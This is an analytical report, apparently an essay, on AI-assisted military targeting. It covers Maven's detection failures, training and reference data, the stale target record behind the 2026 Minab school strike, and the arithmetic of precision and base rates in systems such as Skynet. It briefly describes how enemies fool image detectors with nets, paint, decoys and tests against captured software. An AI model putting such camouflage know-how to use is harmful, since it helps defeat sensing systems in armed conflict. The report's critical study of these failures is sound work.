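Maven's detectors have failed in several new settings. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The models improved to a success rate of about 70 percent in Afghanistan, then fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022 they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell whether a tank had lost its turret, and performed poorly in snow. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

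The most widely quoted comparison with people comes from Bloomberg in 2024. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the 84 and 60 percent figures but applies them to "objects" rather than tanks. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement does not confirm the numbers.

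The comparison includes no figure for soldiers in snow, so it does not show how much worse than people Maven was in bad weather. It also doesn't show how often soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank. According to Manson, the Maven team found it hard to judge whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 percent figure is for analysts working with one unit, the 18th Airborne Corps, and may not hold for others.

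All these figures are now old, and newer public evidence is thinner. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed human detection" as an achievement, but gives no numbers or test conditions. Manson's reporting from 2026 is less favourable. In 2025 developers showed General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said that it worked only some of the time and that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data collected. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can disrupt tracking.

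In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson adds that the US seems prepared to accept more errors at sea than in a city. The argument is that civilian ships will have had time to leave a declared war zone, so whatever remains is probably hostile. This is a prediction about the data the system will encounter. It is wrong for a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning or has nowhere else to go, and a detector that can only register an object's presence won't reveal the error.

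### Synthetic images

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic, or computer-generated, data. A program can use a three-dimensional model of a launcher to produce images of it at any angle, in snow, at dusk or half hidden under a net. Labelling these images takes almost no work, and the labels are certain because the developer chose what to draw. In the Air Force's case, adding synthetic images of missiles seen from overhead might have reduced the errors caused by the change of angle. The method would also work well for emblems, whose shapes and colours are public.

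Generated training images work less well when the developer does not know what the target looks like. An intelligence agency may have only a few blurred photographs of a new launcher, and if it guesses the shape wrongly, the detector will learn the wrong shape. Generated images also tend to be cleaner than real ones, which contain haze, sensor noise and damage from compression. A detector may come to rely on details that exist only in the generated images. Testing it on more images from the same program would not reveal this, so developers need real images for the test set even if they use none for training.

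*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) objects more broadly that synthetic data only imitate reality and often lack accuracy, and that using one AI system to generate training data for another makes it even harder to understand what the second has learned. The article offers no measurements. The objection seems too strong for synthetic data on a vehicle whose dimensions are known, but it is more convincing for data about people. A developer who simulates how militants and aid workers use their phones builds assumptions about both groups into the training data, and the model will learn them as if they were facts.

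NGA says it is exploring "synthetic learning and labeling", without reporting results.

### Retraining during a war

The other remedy is to collect real data in the new conditions and retrain the model on it. After Maven's poor start in Ukraine, the US moved satellites into position and photographed the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Staff then called Microsoft, Amazon and other vendors and had them retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson gives no figure for the improvement.

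A round of training could be done overnight, but fixing Maven's algorithms took much longer. Russia invaded in February 2022, and by May, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing potential targets to Ukraine. Training a single algorithm could require 10,000 accurately labelled images, and of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, only about two dozen were eventually used in Ukraine. Even so, long after it arrived there, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 1,000 in a search of an area 10 kilometres by 10.

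Quick retraining also relies mostly on images of whatever is easiest to photograph. A column of tanks on a road in winter provides thousands of images of tanks in the open but very few of tanks under trees.

Somebody has to notice that a model is failing before developers can retrain it. Probasco describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The programme they took part in updated the software in 90-day cycles, timed to match regular exercises. War can move faster than that. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which is less than half of one cycle.

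False negatives are especially easy to overlook. When a detector marks a lorry as a launcher, an analyst may reject the detection, and developers can add the corrected example to the training data. A launcher that the detector missed does not appear on the analyst's list. If developers retrain only on detections that analysts have checked, the detector will keep missing the same kinds of launcher. To find them, analysts also need to search a random sample of images in which the detector marked nothing, but this is slow, and a busy targeting cell has little reason to do it.

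### Ukraine's archive

Ukraine has data that other armed forces lack. Over more than four years, thousands of ordinary and infrared cameras have filmed large numbers of Russian vehicles, soldiers and drones in combat. Ukraine's main collection for training AI, Avengers AI Labs, contains 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). Most come from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to track the battlefield. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, as Euromaidan Press reported in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026).

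Ukraine has gradually opened its battlefield data to its allies. On 12 March 2026 it announced that they could use the data to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). A partnership with Germany followed in April. On 24 August the UK signed an agreement that made it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage were added to a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users.

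The data is mainly for drones, but a defence source confirmed to the publisher Janes that the UK is also considering it "for decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a detection system trained on the platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all targets in real time. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports more cautiously that systems trained on the data "help identify" about 70 percent of enemy targets. A system that finds 70 percent of targets by itself is more capable than one that helps to find them. Both versions of the claim depend on an estimate of the total number of targets, including those the system missed, but the public figure comes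 with no explanation of how that estimate was made and no false positive rate. It is also hard to compare with Maven's 60 percent from 2024, because the two figures come from different tests and may measure different things.

For a war against Russian forces in Eastern Europe, the archive fills several of the gaps that hurt Maven in 2022. It shows real equipment in winter conditions, filmed from the angles that drones use. It is much less useful to a developer preparing for a war in the Pacific, because footage of tanks in Ukrainian fields does little to help a system recognize Chinese destroyers.

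Battlefield data does little to help AI systems identify civilians. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* notes that much of this data, including Ukraine's, shows combat and lawful targets at the front, which many civilians have fled. A detector trained on this footage may become very good at finding people in a treeline but no better at telling a soldier from a farmer, and it would face a large distribution shift if an army then used it in an inhabited city. The first British project to use Ukrainian data turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, which the UK government wants to use to protect a military base from "protestors and hostile actors". The project involves no weapon, but it shows how quickly battlefield data can be put to use in places where most people are civilians.

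Secrecy also limits what allies can do with the archive. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its soldiers, and that British companies have to work inside a secure system and can't download the underlying images. Because of the delay, the data lack the newest equipment and tactics. The ban on downloads makes it harder to combine the images with Britain's classified archives.

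Federated training could help when secrecy keeps image archives separate. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers, so the images stay where they are. Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. Federated training still can't supply images that none of the owners has.

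### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to a detector. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in an article carried by ThePrint that AI models learn to recognise targets from shapes and colours. A tank crew can alter both cheaply with nets, paint or sheets of metal. Inflatable decoys exploit the same weakness by imitating the shape the detector has learned to recognise.

More data help against tricks that an enemy has already used. Ukraine's ministry says that systems in service at the front can detect camouflaged equipment and people, according to United24 Media, although it gives no detection rate. But Russia's defence ministry now also gives its drone developers access to combat data, as Militarnyi reports in *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. An army that captures a drone with working detection software can also test different nets and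 paints against it until one prevents detection.

Systems that score people have the same problem. If militants learn that frequent phone changes attract attention, they can keep their phones for longer or leave them at home. The old pattern then mainly picks out people who change phones for innocent reasons.

The most dangerous way for an armed group to adapt is to look like civilians. Suppose that a group hides its launchers inside ordinary farm lorries, and that one such lorry in 50 carries a launcher. The lorries look identical from the outside, so the best possible detector would give each a score of 0.02, and no threshold could separate the lorries with launchers from the rest. Millions more exterior images would make the 0.02 more precise but would not help the detector tell the lorries apart.

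Retraining on confirmed cases can even increase the danger to civilians. Viveros Álvarez warns that if enemy fighters use one ambulance, a system might start to treat all ambulances as targets. The example is hypothetical, but the way armed forces collect data makes it plausible. If annotators label an ambulance only when fighters have used it, every labelled ambulance in the archive will be hostile. Developers can prevent that by adding many examples of ordinary ambulances. Analysts still need other evidence to identify an ambulance carrying fighters, such as an intercepted call or footage of armed men getting in.

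## Cleaning data and keeping target records current

Target records become outdated when an army moves a launcher or stops using a building and nobody updates the database. Cleaning data means finding and correcting these outdated entries, along with the mistakes people make when they enter, copy or combine records.

### What cleaning involves

Cleaning the data includes removing duplicate records. Two agencies may each open a record for the same missile launcher, so that a planner sees two launchers. The duplicate is more dangerous if an analyst later learns that the site is now a clinic and corrects one record without knowing about the other, which still lists a launcher.

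Coordinates need checking because small errors matter. A thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 metres, so rounding a position to two decimal places can move it by more than 500 metres. Older maps may use a different model of the earth's shape, which can shift a point by 100 metres or more. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab, Iran, that US missiles hit on 28 February 2026 stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation.

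Names have to match across databases too. English-language reports spell this school's name Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyebeh, Shajara Tayyiba and Shajaret Tayebe. Software that requires identical spelling treats these as four schools. If a developer loosens this rule, the software will match the spellings, but it will also merge different schools, or different men, with similar names. Cleaning can therefore create errors, such as putting one man's phone calls in another man's file.

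Each entry should also include its source and date. Without them, an analyst can't tell three independent confirmations from one old report that three agencies copied. When a site stops being a target, closing the entry with an end date and a reason works better than deleting it, because the next person who finds the site on an old list can see why it is no longer a target.

How often data need cleaning and records need updating depends on how fast the world changes. If 1 percent of sites change use each year and nobody updates the records, the share out of date after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 2 percent after two years, nearly 10 percent after ten and 18 percent after twenty. The 1 percent rate is invented, but the time spans are realistic. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands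 of targets*.

### Training data and reference data

Training data are what a model learns from, whereas reference data are the records, maps and images that a system looks up while in use. Both need cleaning. A single wrong label among thousands of training images changes a model only slightly, but removing its effect requires retraining. If a reference record is wrong, the system will be completely wrong about one place until someone corrects the record, which fixes the next search.

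Tests of a model don't reveal errors in reference data. Suppose a planner asks a platform such as Maven for all naval facilities in an Iranian province. If one record wrongly labels a school as a naval facility, the school will be on the list even if the software correctly finds all the matching records, ranks them and returns their coordinates.

Suppose 2 percent of the records in a list of 1,000 targets are stale, meaning that the site is no longer military. Even a perfect model would yield 20 wrong targets. If the model also misjudges 1 percent of the other 980, it adds about ten more, for a total of about 30. Halving the model's error rate would remove about five wrong targets, while halving the share of stale records would remove ten. Public accuracy figures, such as the 60 percent for Maven's recognition of tanks, measure only the model's performance, not how many records are stale.

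### The strike on the school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first morning of the war with Iran. Staff had heard about the war and were phoning parents to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile, teachers moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for protection, and the second missile hit that area. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

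Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor revised the official Iranian toll down from 168 to 156, a count that includes an unborn child.

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. A wall or fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened, but a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Reuters found that the school appeared in a local business listing and had a website with dozens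 of photographs of the children.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible, and that the strike was a targeting mistake made during an attack on the adjacent base. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but described the school as part of an active base. Legal experts told the Post that being beside or even inside a military compound would not make the school a lawful target.

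### How the record stayed wrong

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in which the school building was coded as a military target. Reports disagree about what the entry contained. One person told the Post that the US had identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether the missiles had missed it or planners had confused it with the school. Later reports describe a naval facility. How to prevent a repeat depends on the error, since an outdated description calls for a fresh look at the site, while a depot entered at the wrong spot calls for better coordinates. Most of the reporting points to an outdated description.

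Each potential target in the DIA's database has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry current. In this case that agency was probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with the process. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the entry.

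The age of the satellite imagery is less certain. The Decoder says it was seven years old and cites The New York Times, but the newspaper's 11 March article does not give that figure. If the figure is right, the images date from about 2019, when commercial satellites had already photographed the coloured walls and a football pitch. Old imagery would then not explain the mistake, because a careful look at those images should have raised doubts. CNN's sources say some of the intelligence, including that on the school, was ten years old, which would date it to around the time the school was separated from the base.

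US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether the command ordered vetting.

Outdated target records can cause deadly errors even without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

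### MIDB and MARS

The official US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, according to The Decoder. The DIA began work in 2018 on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is years behind schedule.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the project in *Defense Intelligence* (2020). It found that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates, could not use machine learning and could not store everything that forces needed. Hundreds of other military systems drew on MIDB, including the main set of targeting tools, so one outdated entry could spread widely. The DIA planned no significant upgrade to MIDB while MARS was in development. Many of the connected systems would need costly modernisation before they could make full use of the new database.

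MARS was supposed to take in data automatically, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB did not contain. As designed, that is close to what the Minab entry needed. But the audit examined how the software project was managed and did not measure how many records were wrong. It made one recommendation, that the DIA write a comprehensive plan for consulting the system's future users, some of whom couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed with the recommendation.

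The audit also describes a division of labour that helps explain how a correct note can fail to change a record. Some organisations only contribute source material, such as images and intercepts, while others, which the auditors call producers, create the authoritative records. An analyst's observation does not change the database until a producer acts on it, which in MIDB is done by hand.

By 2026, both MIDB and MARS contained notices that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of a CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets as quickly as possible. Staff updated the entries they considered most urgent, such as missile launch sites and aircraft, but left many lower-priority entries unchanged. Senior commanders approved the list anyway, for what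 two of CNN's sources called "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

If CNN's three sources are right, the military knew that the entries as a group were too old to use, but the people approving the list may not have known that this one was a school.

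### The dispute over the role of AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. They called the strike a common, if sometimes devastating, kind of human error in war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. His sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

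AI could have caught the error, since the web page and the business listing were both available. But the US military was using an AI-assisted platform that morning, and the school was still on the target list. AI can prevent such errors only if someone has connected it to the right data and set it to check targets against that data.

The account changed on 19 September, when Bloomberg reported the findings of an unreleased Pentagon investigation, citing officials who took part in it. The fullest retelling, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), comes from a partisan newsletter. Its headline is misleading, because the text lists over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. According to the officials, Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes,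 and some Central Command personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which carries a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, includes the same point about what personnel expected. Both articles draw on the same US reporting, so the match supports the accuracy of Erfan's retelling but does not independently confirm the finding.

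The investigators also described cuts to the staff who might have caught the error. The Pentagon had reduced its civilian harm teams by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. No civilian harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair description of who maintains the database, but some staff who used the software apparently believed that it checked the age of the intelligence, which the company regarded as the military's job. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

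Separating the source of the wrong entry from the failure to catch it resolves much of the disagreement. The outdated data came from the DIA, and there is no public evidence that a model invented the target. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. The September findings concern what happened next, when software let staff assemble a list faster than they could recheck it and gave some of them reason to think the rechecking was taken care of. The officials who cited human error in March may therefore have been right about the cause but left out part of the explanation.

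It is unclear whether Maven itself recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg reported that it did, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if so, AI did not necessarily find the target, because a platform can recommend a site by ranking an existing entry. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding.

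### What the Pentagon has not published

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. Cooper said in May that the investigation was nearing its end, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Without the report, outsiders can't see the database entry, the images that staff used, the name of whoever approved the target or a log of what Maven displayed.

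A separate intelligence review had not started by early July. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that analysts finished two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but nobody ordered the third, in which the DIA normally examines all the imagery and other intelligence. Sources told CNN that omitting this stage was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years.

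Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran avoid mistakes. Asked whether he would release the findings, Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

### Checking records against public maps

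Some targeting experts want software to compare every target record with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. This cheap check would very probably have worked for Minab, given the website, the business listing and the play area visible on Google Earth.

A map check can be more specific than the warnings that commanders bypassed, and this is its main advantage. If 600 entries in the list of 1,000 targets with 20 stale records are old enough to trigger a general warning about age, rechecking them at half an hour each takes 300 hours, and an officer under pressure would be tempted to skip it. A map check that flagged 16 of the 20 stale records and, by mistake, 5 percent of the 980 sound ones would produce 65 flags. Rechecking those would take about 33 hours, which four or five analysts could finish in a day, though four stale records would still get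 through. These rates are invented, and the reporting on the proposal gives no test results.

Public maps are less detailed in poor and remote areas, so checking targets against them would protect a village clinic less well than a city hospital. They also miss temporary uses, such as a warehouse where displaced families are sleeping. The lack of a civilian marking on a map must never count as confirmation that a site is military.

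The search distance is also hard to set. If the software looks for schools within 100 metres of each target, it will flag many real bases in towns, and staff may learn to dismiss the flags. If it looks only within 20 metres, it will miss a school when a map pin is slightly misplaced. Building outlines, where they exist, would work better than single points.

An enemy can also edit public maps. An armed group could label its headquarters a school, so a flag should start a review and not remove the target automatically. The risk of false labels is a weak reason to drop the check, because an analyst can review one in half an hour and missing a real school can lead to a strike that kills a classroom of children.

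Getting commanders to act on a flag is harder than flagging an outdated record. At Minab, the databases reportedly already showed that the information needed updating, and commanders went ahead. They might also disregard a better warning unless the software blocks a flagged target until a named officer has looked at recent imagery and recorded a reason for clearing it. Such a block would slow down the first day of a campaign, when commanders least want delays.

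Palantir's new function also depends on connections between systems, because it can find conflicts only between records it can reach. If the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note is still not connected to the target database, a second review of the intelligence on file would again show a naval facility.

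## What an error rate means: precision, base rates and scale

Wrong labels, unfamiliar conditions and stale records can all lead a system to mark people who are not targets or miss people who are. An error rate is the number of such mistakes divided by a total. Most of the confusion about published rates is about which total was used, because "10 percent" could mean 10 percent of everyone the system searched, of the real targets, or of the people it marked.

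### Four outcomes and four measures

Comparing a system's output with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes:

| | Really a target | Not a target |
|---|---|---|
| **System marks it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **System does not mark it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The most common measures are fractions of these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

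precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Take a hypothetical system that searches a population of 1,000,000, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Its recall is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 1 percent. It marks 27,000 of the fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 other people, so

precision = 27,000 / (27,000 + 9,700) = 0.74

About one in four people the system marks is not a fighter. A manufacturer could still honestly advertise the system as 98.7 percent accurate, because accuracy also counts the 960,300 people it correctly leaves unmarked.

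High accuracy is easy to achieve when targets are rare. Software that marked nobody as a target would classify 97 percent of this population correctly.

### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

In everyday use, "90 percent accurate" can refer to any of these measures. For the same million people, the number of civilians at risk depends heavily on which one it is:

| What the 90% refers to | People wrongly marked |
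|---|---|
| Precision, if the system finds 27,000 fighters | 3,000 |
| Accuracy | 70,000 to 100,000 |
| Share of non-fighters correctly left unmarked | 97,000 |
| Recall | Anything from 0 to 970,000 |

The range for accuracy follows from counting the mistakes. A system that classifies 90 percent of a million people correctly makes 100,000 mistakes, and at most 30,000 of them can be missed fighters.

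Specialists mix up these measures too. Wolf's legal study *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a method wrongly classifies non-targets as targets. But in a later example about people who are targets with 99 percent probability, it gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is a share of the marked people rather than of the non-targets. If half of the 30,000 fighters meet this standard, as in Wolf's example, 1 in 100 marked people is about 150 civilians, whereas 1 in 100 non-fighters is 9,700.

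The false positive rate has no clear denominator for detectors that search images, because every patch of ground in a satellite image could count as a non-target. Developers often count false alarms per image or per area instead. Maven's reported ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine is a figure of this type. At that rate, a detector that found 18 of the 20 launchers in an area of 100 square kilometres would also produce 1,000 false alarms, a precision of less than 2 percent.

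### How the base rate changes precision

The base rate is the share of real targets in the whole population that is searched, 3 percent in the example. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

To reach 90 percent precision while still finding 27,000 fighters, the system could wrongly mark no more than 3,000 people. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

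Now suppose only 3,000 of the million people are fighters and the software stays the same. It finds 2,700 of them and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 997,000, or 9,970 people. Precision falls to 21 percent, so nearly four out of five marked people are not fighters. Accuracy rises slightly, to 99.0 percent.

This problem may not show up in a developer's own test. If the test set contains 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same system marks 450 fighters and five civilians, and its precision is 99 percent. A commander can infer almost nothing from that figure about the system's precision in a city where one person in 300 is a fighter.

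People often overlook base rates, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how this habit affects reliance on AI, gives the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram finds 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, but only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have breast cancer, because only 1 percent of all the women screened have it. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on software that detects structural damage, warns of the same mistake with any detector of rare events. Screening can still be useful because a positive result leads to further tests. People flagged by a targeting system would need similar follow-up before anyone treated them as fighters.

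Armed forces can raise the base rate by using other intelligence to narrow the search. If one person in ten in the smaller group is a fighter, the system in the example has a precision of 91 percent. That assumes its false positive rate stays at 1 percent, which is optimistic. Civilians in such a group are likely to include the fighters' relatives and neighbours, whose calls and movements resemble the fighters' more than a random civilian's do.

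### Many chances to match by accident

It might seem that a system could avoid most false positives by requiring many suspicious signs at once. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how badly this intuition can fail. Suppose that a system checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as visits to particular places, and an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the calculation is different. An innocent person matches five on average, and the number varies from person to person roughly according to a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

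P(15 or more matches) ≈ 0.000226

In a city of a million innocent people, that is about 226 false alerts.

Whether 226 false positives is a lot depends on how many real targets are on the list. If the list also had 27,000 correctly marked fighters, the false positives would be less than 1 percent of it. If the system were looking for couriers and correctly marked 50, the false positives would be 82 percent of the list.

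The number of false alerts also grows quickly as attributes are added, which is more worrying. If the system checks 2,000 attributes and the threshold stays at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and the same formula gives about 83,000 false alerts. The Israeli commander who described a "target machine" in his 2021 book wrote, as quoted by Abraham, "The more information, and the more variety, the better." For a rule that counts matches, this is wrong unless the threshold rises with the amount of data.

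The same arithmetic applies to differences between people. Someone in a heavily watched district who is twice as likely to match each attribute has about 370 times the usual chance of a false alert. Pollanen concludes that such bias is mathematically inevitable and that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. That seems too strong for systems like Lavender. A model that learns from examples can give little weight to attributes that are common among civilians. The analysis also leaves out how well a system detects real targets, so it can't show how many a higher threshold would miss. But it does show that a long list of matches may be weak evidence against a person.

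Face recognition is more likely to produce a false match when it searches a larger database. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites reports that Israel uses face recognition in Gaza at checkpoints and on drone footage. Confirming a man's claimed identity takes one comparison, but identifying an unknown man means comparing his face with every face in a database. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If it compares each passer-by with a list of 10,000 wanted people, someone who is not on the list has a 9.5 percent chance of matching at least one of them.

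### Skynet: seven couriers and 55 million phones

Skynet, a US program that scored phone users in Pakistan, is a real case with published error figures. The NSA's *SKYNET*, a June 2012 slide presentation later leaked by Edward Snowden, describes an experiment with the program. Analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for similar patterns of use among about 55 million phones.

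Seven couriers are too few to split into training and test sets, so the analysts left out one courier at a time, trained a model on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to targets, which is reasonable if couriers are rare.

Their first method compared each phone with the couriers' average behaviour. At a threshold that found half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false positive rate fell to 0.008 percent.

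A false positive rate of 0.18 percent, "very low" according to the slides, amounts to 99,000 phones out of 55 million, and a rate of 0.008 percent amounts to 4,400. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside the US government knows and the government itself may not have known. If there were 100, the better model would have flagged 50 of them along with 4,400 other phones, a precision of about 1 percent. With 1,000 couriers, precision would have been about 10 percent. Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers for half of the flagged phones to belong to them. There is no sign that the NSA ever used a list this long. The analysts looked mainly at the 100 and 500 highest-scoring phones.

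The measured rates are also unreliable. Seven phones are too few for a precise estimate of recall, and the false positive rate of 0.008 percent is based on only eight of 100,000 test phones. It is unclear whether the random phones used for training were separate from those used for testing. If they were the same, the measured false positive rate was probably too low, because models do better on examples they were trained on.

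The slides also report a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10. The analysts calculated this by dividing 1 by each courier's place in the ranking and averaging the results. Two couriers in second and fifth place would produce almost all of that figure, even if the other five were far down the list, so it does not mean that couriers typically came tenth.

For the full 55 million phones, the analysts had no ground truth, so they counted how many of the top 500 were already under surveillance. They found 21, whereas chance would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it does suggest that the model had found a real pattern, though not necessarily one that identified couriers. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, found that the people already under surveillance included members of Pakistan's own intelligence agency and someone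 described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers, taxi drivers or anyone else who travelled similarly.

The highest-scoring person who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore was apparently Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide identifies him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. The accusation may not have originated with Skynet, since he already had a number on a US terrorism watch list. But the analysts presented him as an example of what the program could do. A journalist who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to the same places as its couriers, and phone records alone can't show why he went.

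No public evidence links any strike to a Skynet score. The analysts called their results "preliminary", and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was talking about phone records in general.

### What Lavender's 10 percent leaves open

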